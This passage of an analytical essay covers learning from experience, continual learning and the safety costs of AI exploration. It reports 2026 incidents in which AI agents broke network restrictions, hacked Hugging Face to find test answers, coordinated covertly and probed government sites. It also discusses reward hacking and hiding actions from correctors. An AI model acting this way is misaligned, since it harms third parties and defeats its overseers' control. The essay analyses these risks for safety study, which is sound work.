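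In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so that exactly what pretraining had covered was known. Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts, but only when the problems were just beyond its current ability. Skills carried over to a setting when it made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it was almost absent. Like Yue and colleagues' result, this suggests that later learning builds on what the model learned from the fixed corpus, though it can go further.

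Part of the dispute is about what it means to say that a model "can" solve a problem. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. No corpus contained that proof. If the pretrained model needs a trillion attempts to find a proof and the trained one needs a hundred, training has added an ability for every practical purpose. The pretrained model might have found the proof eventually, but that doesn't show it already had the ability, since random typing would also find it eventually.

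### A test that requires exploration

All this training uses problems that a person or program has already stated, whereas a child in a new room has to work out what there is to do. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this ability with 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but gets no instructions. It has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

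The score rewards efficient exploration. If a strong human tester finishes a level in $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the tester therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. The foundation rejected levels that random play could solve more often than once in 10,000 tries. At least two of the ten first-time human testers completed each game.

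The best ARC-AGI-3 score in March was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about what a player would get by finishing every level with a quarter more actions than the human baseline.

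These figures come from the standard set-up used for every company's model, which OpenAI disputed. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize replied that identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

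The foundation now publishes results for both set-ups. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with these features at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different set-ups. When the set-up is the same, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

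Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. The gap between the set-ups matters for the question of chosen experience because exploring helps only if the player remembers what it tried and why. A model that loses its reasoning after every key press has to work out the game again each time.

Astra's result is strong evidence that a system pretrained on a fixed corpus can learn to explore unfamiliar surroundings, but it does not show which stage of training produced the ability. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that training on many lookalike games could raise scores without making a system better at anything else. The 25 public games have been available since March, though the private ones are deliberately different. ARC Prize also notes that the games always respond the same way to the same action and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

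### Which kinds of choosing training restores

The argument against fixed data depends on the premise that later training does not restore the ability to choose one's own experience. That premise is false for encountering one's own mistakes, because every method in this section trains a model on its own attempts. The feedback is less informative than a child's, since a child who spills milk sees where it went, while the model may get only a score of zero.

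The premise mostly holds for choosing examples, because developers still pick the problems in ordinary reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero and AlphaProof's variations are exceptions, but both need a computer to check the answers. It isn't clear how much a model gains by picking its own problems. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues' model did about as well with its own problems as with a modest set of human ones, but its own were Python puzzles and the human ones were mathematics, so the result could reflect the subject as well as who chose the problems. A yoked experiment would separate these effects by training two copies of a model on the same problems, with only one copy setting them.

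Whether a model can intervene depends on what it can affect during training. A model that submits the answer to a sum changes nothing and observes only its reward. A model that can run code can change one line and see whether the error disappears, which is the same kind of experiment as turning on one of the two lamps by hand. This kind of training restores the ability to intervene on software. To experiment on the hallway lamps, the model would need a switch or a simulator, and a simulator would contain only the wiring its author put in. Yue and colleagues suggest repeated interaction with an environment as one way for models to exceed their starting ability.

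The premise is strongest when it comes to continuing to choose over time. During training, earlier choices do affect later experience. AlphaZero's improved play brought it to new positions, and Absolute Zero uses problems it has generated as examples when generating new ones. But this ends when the developers stop training, so a model that works out the rules of one ARC-AGI-3 game begins the next with the same weights.

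## Learning from a continuing stream of experience

A system would have to keep learning after release to go on choosing its own experience. This is the central idea of Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay. They want systems to learn from a *stream of experience*, one long, continuing sequence of actions and observations. Today's systems instead train on millions of short exercises that end before release.

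### The argument

The essay's first premise is that human data is running out. Silver and Sutton write that most sources good enough to improve a strong system "have either already been, or soon will be consumed." That is roughly right if training runs keep growing, but models of known size had used only a modest share of public text by mid-2026.

They add that a corpus contains its writers' shared mistakes and nothing that people have yet to discover. A system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. A model can read about those tests, but not about future experiments that will overturn current ideas.

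The third premise is that the data must improve as the learner does, because a strong learner soon outgrows any fixed way of generating data. Reinforcement learning supports this. A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so a fixed set of problems eventually stops teaching it anything. But developers can also replace easy problems with harder ones, so the premise implies that the data has to change, but not that the learner has to change it.

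Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement over human data and eventually far exceed it in quantity. Their leading example, AlphaProof, began with a language model pretrained on human text, so it is evidence for adding experience to human data rather than replacing that data.

### Four features, and a health assistant

The essay describes four features that such systems would have and illustrates them with an assistant that looks after someone's health.

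The assistant connects to the user's wearable devices and tracks her sleep, activity and diet for months. It adjusts its advice to long-term trends and can accept a worse short-term result for a later benefit.

**Grounded actions and observations.** A chatbot receives text from a user and returns text. The health assistant would also read sensors and run programs, and a scientific system might point a telescope or move a robotic arm. Silver and Sutton see early versions of this in systems that run the code they write or operate a computer through its screen.

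**Grounded rewards.** In much of today's training, a person, or a model trained on people's ratings, judges whether advice sounds good. The health assistant's reward would instead depend on how the user's resting heart rate, sleep and step count changed afterwards. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on a rater's judgement limits performance, because the system can't discover strategies that raters undervalue. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether they liked a cake after eating it.

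To plan from experience, the assistant would use a world model to predict, for example, how the user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast. It would compare the predictions, choose a recommendation, and correct the model when the prediction turned out wrong.

Sutton considers planning the largest gap in the field. In an interview that he and Javed gave Sequoia Capital, he said that no system had learned a model and then planned with it, but his own essay cites a program that did this in Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovered itself. An athlete makes such an abstraction by inventing a private name for one part of a movement.

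### What a stream adds to short episodes

In current reinforcement learning for language models, an episode ends when the model submits its answer. Some episodes include many steps, such as running code and reading the errors, but only a small change in the weights carries over from one episode to the next.

Suppose the health assistant can recommend a hard running plan or a gentle one. On the hard plan, the user takes 2,000 more steps a day than usual for four weeks, then hurts her knee and takes 1,000 fewer than usual for the other 22 weeks of the half-year. On the gentle plan, she takes 500 more than usual throughout. If training scores each piece of advice after one week, the hard plan scores higher by 1,500 steps a day. Over the half-year, however, the hard plan averages about 540 steps a day below her usual level, and a learner can discover this only by following her for that long.

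Learning from a stream also makes it harder to compare alternatives. A model in ordinary training can compare several attempts at the same problem, but the user lives through each month only once, so the assistant can't find out what the gentle plan would have done for the same knee in the same month. It can try different advice in different weeks, which is a real intervention, but it gets few trials, all from one person who changes over time.

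The data in a stream may also arrive in an awkward order, with weeks of similar observations in a row. Pretraining avoids this by shuffling documents, so each small batch mixes subjects such as law, cookery and program code.

### Forgetting

All of a network's skills share the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Javed said that the simplest way to learn from a stream, updating the whole model after each new example, badly damages what the model already knows.

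The damage can be severe. In a small 2019 experiment, van de Ven and Tolias taught a network to recognise handwritten digits in five stages, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. At the end, it classified about 20% of all test digits correctly, the score it would get by recognising only the last two digits it had learned. A network trained on all ten digits mixed together scored about 98%.

Slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier digits did not help, and the score stayed at about 20%. The same method scored about 99% when the test revealed which pair each digit came from. The network could evidently still tell a 0 from a 1 but had never learned to tell a 0 from an 8, because it never saw the two in the same stage. Without that information, a rehearsal method that stored 2,000 old images and kept practising on them scored about 95%.

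Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable." His main remedy is to give every weight its own learning speed:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the new example and $\alpha_i$ is the step size for weight $w_i$. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. The system would also learn the step sizes, which sets this apart from the protection that failed on the digits. But the digits suggest that keeping old weights safe is only part of the problem, because the learner must also connect new things to old ones that are no longer in front of it. Javed doesn't think developers could apply the method to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned the step sizes along with everything else. Sutton spoke of this as something he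 hopes to achieve in the next couple of years, and he gave no results for large models.

### Losing the capacity to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photo apart. The tasks did not become harder, but accuracy on the newest one fell from about 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, which is about as well as a far simpler network without hidden layers does.

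Part of the explanation is that a network's random starting weights give training many different units to build on. As training continues, more units stop responding to anything and this variety runs out. Accuracy did not decline when Dohare and colleagues used their remedy, continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights.

The experiment measured only how well the network learned its current task, so it doesn't show that the remedy prevents forgetting. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, which has far more spare capacity and was trained on far more varied data. Large models may be slower to lose the ability to learn, or may lose it in different ways.

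People keep this ability for decades. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

### Rewards that arrive late or can't be measured

In their 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutton how a system could learn from something like founding a company, where the payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning. The system learns an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will eventually follow from situation $s$, and every change in that estimate serves as immediate feedback:

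$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

As before, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece and then raises the estimate to 60%. With $\gamma$ equal to one, $\delta$ is 0.1, and training immediately strengthens the choice to capture, long before the game ends. A founder who signs a first customer gets the same kind of early signal.

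The method works well for games, but in *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, does not find it compelling as an account of how people build companies. He suspects that something other than reinforcement learning is going on. One difficulty is learning accurate estimates. A chess program plays millions of games to the end and can check an estimated 60% chance of winning against the results, whereas a founder sees one or two outcomes in a career. Discounting is another difficulty. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day, a payoff ten years away counts for practically nothing today. For the payoff to keep about half its value, $\gamma$ has to be around 0.9998, and the estimate then depends on thousands of uncertain days.

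Many goals have no single number that measures progress. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could turn a goal such as "improve my fitness" into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant would learn to raise this score, and the user's reports of satisfaction would adjust how the network calculates it, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. The essay reports no experiment testing this idea. The idea also brings back some of the human judgement that grounded rewards were meant to replace, though the user now judges results instead of proposed actions.

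Karpathy doubts that success in games transfers to open-ended goals. He calls Go a harder version of tic-tac-toe, because it is simple and closed, and finds it hard to see what would serve as the rules and the winner in ordinary life. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones, but they think that connecting systems to real measurements will make this possible. That seems plausible for a goal like improving fitness. It's less clear which measurement would show whether a system had written a good history of Portugal.

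### Whether pretraining is the wrong place to start

Karpathy's main objection is that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution provided a starting point. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on data from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution." Pretraining gets the network to the point where it can begin learning by trial and error.

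In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project that tried to train a system to use web pages by keyboard and mouse without starting from a language model. The system pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now train such systems successfully by building on language models.

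Patel countered that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to record the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining supplies both, because a network that learns to predict text picks up facts and also general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory, and he would like to remove many of those facts.

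Sutton rejects the idea of starting from a language model. He told Patel that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that nothing in a language model defines the right thing to say. Patel objected that a language model does make such guesses, since it predicts the next token and adjusts to the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model itself should say, whereas knowing the world means predicting how the world will respond. His point is fair for a model that has only copied experts, since such a model can expect a prize in whichever box it opens. It's weaker for models that have since trained on mathematics or programming, where a checker does define the right answer.

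His other reason is that researchers who build in human knowledge have always lost to people who started with methods that improve with more computing. They could in principle switch to those methods, but he says they become attached to the knowledge. AlphaZero's superiority to AlphaGo is the usual example, though Go has exact rules. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long and concluded that it can obviously help a model learn from real outcomes.

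The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends," and Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, so long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton also expects developers to copy a trained system instead of starting each new one from scratch, so the copies would begin with prior knowledge. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether current models can keep learning.

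### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

Karpathy thinks Sutton never fully answered the point that language models already adapt after release, through their prompts and notes. In a footnote to their essay, Silver and Sutton count adaptation "in-context based on feedback from the environment" as reinforcement learning, which supports Karpathy, although Sutton is stricter in his interviews.

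A model retains text in its prompt in much more detail than text it trained on. Patel compared the two for Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The weights have room for roughly 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its prompt, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory.

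Storing that detail requires a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million-token prompt would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Someone who works with an assistant for years would fill many such prompts, so the assistant has to summarise, and each summary loses some of the detail.

The best evidence that notes can help a lot is that GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features than without them, although its weights did not change in either case. But each game is short, and a player can write down its rules in a few sentences. The skill in Javed's example, pronouncing "Paris", is harder to put into notes. Nobody else can tell him how to move his tongue, because the same movements in another mouth would make a different sound, and he could hardly write the skill down himself. Notes probably suit facts and rules, such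 as a client who wants invoices on Fridays, better than skills that depend on thousands of small adjustments.

Sutton argues that both are necessary in the end because the world is far larger than any system that learns about it, a view he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and customers, and nobody could have put all of that into a training corpus. The argument is a persuasive reason to keep learning, but it offers little help in deciding where to store what is learned. To settle that, someone could give two copies of a model the same months of work, let one keep notes, update the weights of the other, and test both on new and old tasks.

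### Where things stand in late 2026

Several new companies have taken up the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence," according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining. This is much more radical than adding a stream of experience to a language model.

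By April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established commercial product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). In September it named six more "cofounders", several of them from Google DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). The funding and hires show confidence in Silver, whose reputation rests largely on games, but they are not evidence that the method works outside games.

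Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has founded Core Automation. Both companies put learning without a separate training phase at the centre of their plans. Javed argues that the large laboratories can't do the same, because a new method would at first perform worse than the products they sell.

Large laboratories and universities have nevertheless published research on the problem. In 2025 a Google team proposed "nested learning", in which some parts of a network change quickly to absorb new information and others change slowly to preserve old knowledge. The same year Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a language model with 7 billion weights to write its own study notes about a passage and then fine-tune on them. Without seeing the passage again, it answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 32.7%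 before fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage itself. The model therefore gained from choosing the form of its own training data. But it still forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones, and its scores on them declined.

Among released products, the clearest case of learning from use comes from Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing code. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In September 2025 Cursor reported that it was training Tab by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. An accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one cost 0.25, and making no suggestion earned nothing. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of acceptance, its average reward is

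$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model learns to stay silent when that chance is below one in four. The company released an updated model, collected reactions to it for an hour or two, and trained again.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. The gain came from better decisions about when to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether the suggestions themselves improved.

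Cursor avoids most of the obstacles. Programmers react within seconds, so rewards come quickly and are easy to measure, and data from many users arrives in large mixed batches, which limits forgetting. Javed counts Tab and Cursor's larger Composer model as real continual learning, but objects that the mixing also prevents the model from learning what one person wants, because each user's reactions have almost no weight among everyone else's.

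## The safety costs of systems that explore on their own

A bad suggestion from Cursor's Tab model only briefly irritates a programmer, so Cursor can let the model learn by trial and error which suggestions people reject. Other mistakes do far more damage, and nobody can undo them. A system that learns only from its own attempts can learn that an action is harmful only by taking it, so it will sometimes do harm.

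Suppose an untested action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible damage. A single system that takes it once will almost certainly get away with it. If 1,000 copies of the system each take it once, the chance of at least one accident is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

Copying a trained system costs little, so developers can easily make that many copies. If the copies take turns and all stop after the first accident, there will be at most one accident, but there is still a 63% chance that it happens. If they all act at once, there is also a 26% chance of two or more.

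Testing the action beforehand has the same problem. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without an accident. If the risk really is 1 in 1,000, those trials have a 95% chance of causing the damage the developer wanted to rule out.

A better way of exploring doesn't remove the difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If a learner can't tell them apart, trying either one risks permanent low reward, and ignoring either one risks missing the high reward. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can make up for any error later, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt. Those assumptions hold for a game of Go but not for driving,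 where a car can hit a pedestrian.

### Three sources of harm

A system can cause harm because it doesn't know what an action will do, because its reward measures the wrong thing, or because it acts outside its permitted limits. The health assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine could cause harm in all three ways. It might recommend a sleeping remedy without knowing that the remedy reacts badly with the user's heart medicine. If its reward counts steps on a wrist tracker, it might suggest that she shake her wrist while watching television. Or it might read her husband's messages to find out why she sleeps badly, although she gave it access only to her own data.

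Better knowledge would prevent the accident with the remedy but not the other two, because in those cases the assistant could predict exactly what would happen and still get a higher reward by going ahead.

Exploration by itself causes only the harm that comes from ignorance, but it makes the other two kinds more likely. A learner that tries many things is more likely to find a loophole in its reward or a gap in its restrictions, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behavior more frequent. A model that has only been pretrained may have read about such loopholes, but its training has not rewarded it for using them.

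### What the remedies cost

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives simulated robots a backup controller that intervenes to prevent falls during training. Including the falls needed to train the backup, this reduced total falls by a factor of 21 for one simulated body, 2.8 for another and 2 for a third. For a fourth body, weak backup controllers led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training. The paper warns that fewer falls in simulation do not guarantee safety in the real world. A learner in simulation finds out only about dangers that the simulator's author included.

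A developer can also limit which actions the system may take. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, alternate between finding the largest zone in which the system can stay safe given what it knows and exploring that zone to improve the system's model of its surroundings. With a better model, the system can identify more of its surroundings as safe, so the zone grows. On classic control tasks the system never broke a safety rule. But the zone eventually stops growing, and the system learns nothing about what lies beyond it. Such methods also can't start unless the system already knows some safe action.

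The remedy with the most exact theory is asking a person first. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a system that meets a new situation at every step and can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what he would do. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of getting through step $t$ without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

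$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t,$$

and the aim is to bring this close to the mentor's own chance. They assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking him again.

Even with that assumption, a system that asks the mentor for help at a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor never would. Suppose the system takes a million actions spread evenly across 10,000 kinds of situation, and the right action in one kind gives no clue about the others. Each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system can ask only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation and gets about half of them wrong. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Ten thousand questions, one in each kind of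 situation, would make it safe, but they would not be enough for a longer task with more kinds of situation.

The outlook is better if the mentor's rule belongs to a set simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, for example one with a finite VC dimension. In that example, situations must also not cluster too tightly. The system gives each candidate rule a weight, checks with the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of rules that disagreed with him. It mostly follows the rules with high weights, but it also asks him whenever the situation is unlike any in which he took the action it is about to take. As the task gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

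They can shrink very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the bound on the extra risk falls like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of a million steps with a question | How much longer the task must be to halve the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8 times |
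| 2 | 25% | 32 times |
| 5 | 53% | 2,048 times |
| 10 | 72% | 2.1 million times |

These are upper bounds, so a real system may do better. Still, a system in a hospital or on the open internet needs far more than ten numbers to describe its situation.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to systems whose actions affect which situations come next and which must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a system that follows a mentor at random intervals, to learn strategies it would otherwise miss, and hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to do badly. All these methods need a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

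A mentor can also be too expensive to consult at scale. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a system that has no mentor but can decline to act, with no gain or loss. This caution works when new situations resemble familiar ones. If every situation is very different from familiar ones, the system has no safe way to learn where acting would be beneficial.

Gradual release limits how much damage a mistake can do. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing an accident, and a developer lets ten copies try it before the other 990, the chance of an accident in the first group is about 1%. Ten trials are too few to reliably reveal a risk that small, but they would probably reveal a risk of one in three. Gradual release takes longer, and it still misses harm that comes late, such as the knee injury after four weeks of hard running. A small trial also misses harm that arises only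 when many copies interact.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, to decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have had no internet access gained it. They then searched for the answers to their test by breaking into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them cooperated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

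The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its own products or customers' data. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI mentions significant cost and delay to its research but gives no figure.

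Ignorance of consequences explains little of this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the scope of the task, but it continued. OpenAI names cheating as a primary cause, and also blames the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking because they expected a stricter check on how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

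Exploration contributed both during the attack and earlier, in training. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. In one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to find hidden files, inspect settings and test the limits of its tools became more frequent, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. The model found the shortcuts by trying things, but it acquired the habit of using them because training rewarded them. With the same exploration and a reward that detected cheating, it would probably have learned much less of this behaviour.

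Most of the evidence about that training comes from OpenAI. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also describes clear failures of supervision. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs like these. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and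 instructions of the released ChatGPT.

The second incident happened on 20 September, during a training run. The task was to find information about the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

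Although nobody has reported any damage from the September run, it better illustrates the risks of exploration because OpenAI says its reward already penalised this behaviour. A penalty makes further attempts less likely, but it can't prevent the first one. That would have been acceptable in a simulator, but this attempt reached the real internet.

A third set of incidents involved US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while gathering and distributing information. In one case they found access keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another they posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, elsewhere online. The information was public in both cases, and the agencies reported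 no damage. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

In late September OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This was its second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences further, and that it would not resume training the model from the September run. It expects to need to pause again as AI develops. These pauses are one drawback of training by trial and error, since a developer that trains only on stored text has no such runs to stop.

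### Whether experience can correct its own mistakes

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a system that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that one that moves away from human data and ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also list safety benefits. A system that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or society changes, whereas a fixed system may go on behaving as before. It could also detect that its behaviour is distressing people and change that behaviour. Developers could correct a bad reward step by step, for example by changing the reward of a system told to make paperclips when people became concerned, before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement.

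The last benefit applies to drug trials but hardly to software. In July, OpenAI's agents took about two days to go from obtaining their first Hugging Face credentials to having broad control of several of its systems.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that their plan for the reward would produce systems that don't care about people. If the health assistant's reward depends on the user's step count, the assistant can attach her tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on her satisfaction, the assistant can pressure her into reporting that she is satisfied.

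Byrnes thinks that letting user feedback adjust the reward doesn't help if every possible version of the reward leads to dangerous behaviour. He compares choosing among those versions to picking a spot in a snake pit.

Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting a very capable system. Developers who dislike what a system does can now switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to work for a while yet, but a system that plans well enough will treat correction as another obstacle, and may hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. The step-by-step correction that Silver and Sutton describe works only if the system makes its mistakes in the open and makes small ones first.

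One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward cheating anyway to build extremely capable systems, since a system that cheats on its training tasks doesn't learn the real ones. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to solve it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, which is the kind of repair Byrnes expects to work for now. But the September model circumvented its restrictions even though its reward already penalised this, so a correct reward was not enough. Byrnes hasn't shown that every reward based on real measurements must fail. He offers to find the loophole in any reward anyone writes down, which is a fair challenge, but his worst predictions concern systems that plan much better than today's.

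Byrnes's argument also gives a reason to value the fixed corpus. A pretrained model continues text as people would, so it picks up much of how people normally treat one another. A system trained only on reward doesn't start with this. In July some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. That fits his view, but OpenAI also trains its models directly to behave well, so the refusals may not come from the corpus.

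### Systems that never act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing powerful systems that do not act at all. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that proposes theories to explain the available observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would give probabilities, so the system would report its uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own. It could also check the actions other systems propose, estimating how likely each is to cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

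Such a system can't cheat on a reward for its actions or break out of a test to find the answers, because it takes no actions. But somebody else has to do every experiment it needs, as with the two hallway lamps. If people check each suggestion, science can go no faster than they can check. If they carry out every suggestion without thinking, the system is in effect acting through them. The guard also has no more data than the systems it guards on what a truly new action does, because nobody has any. It can refuse whenever it is unsure, but then Plaut's problem returns, and the system never learns where acting would help.

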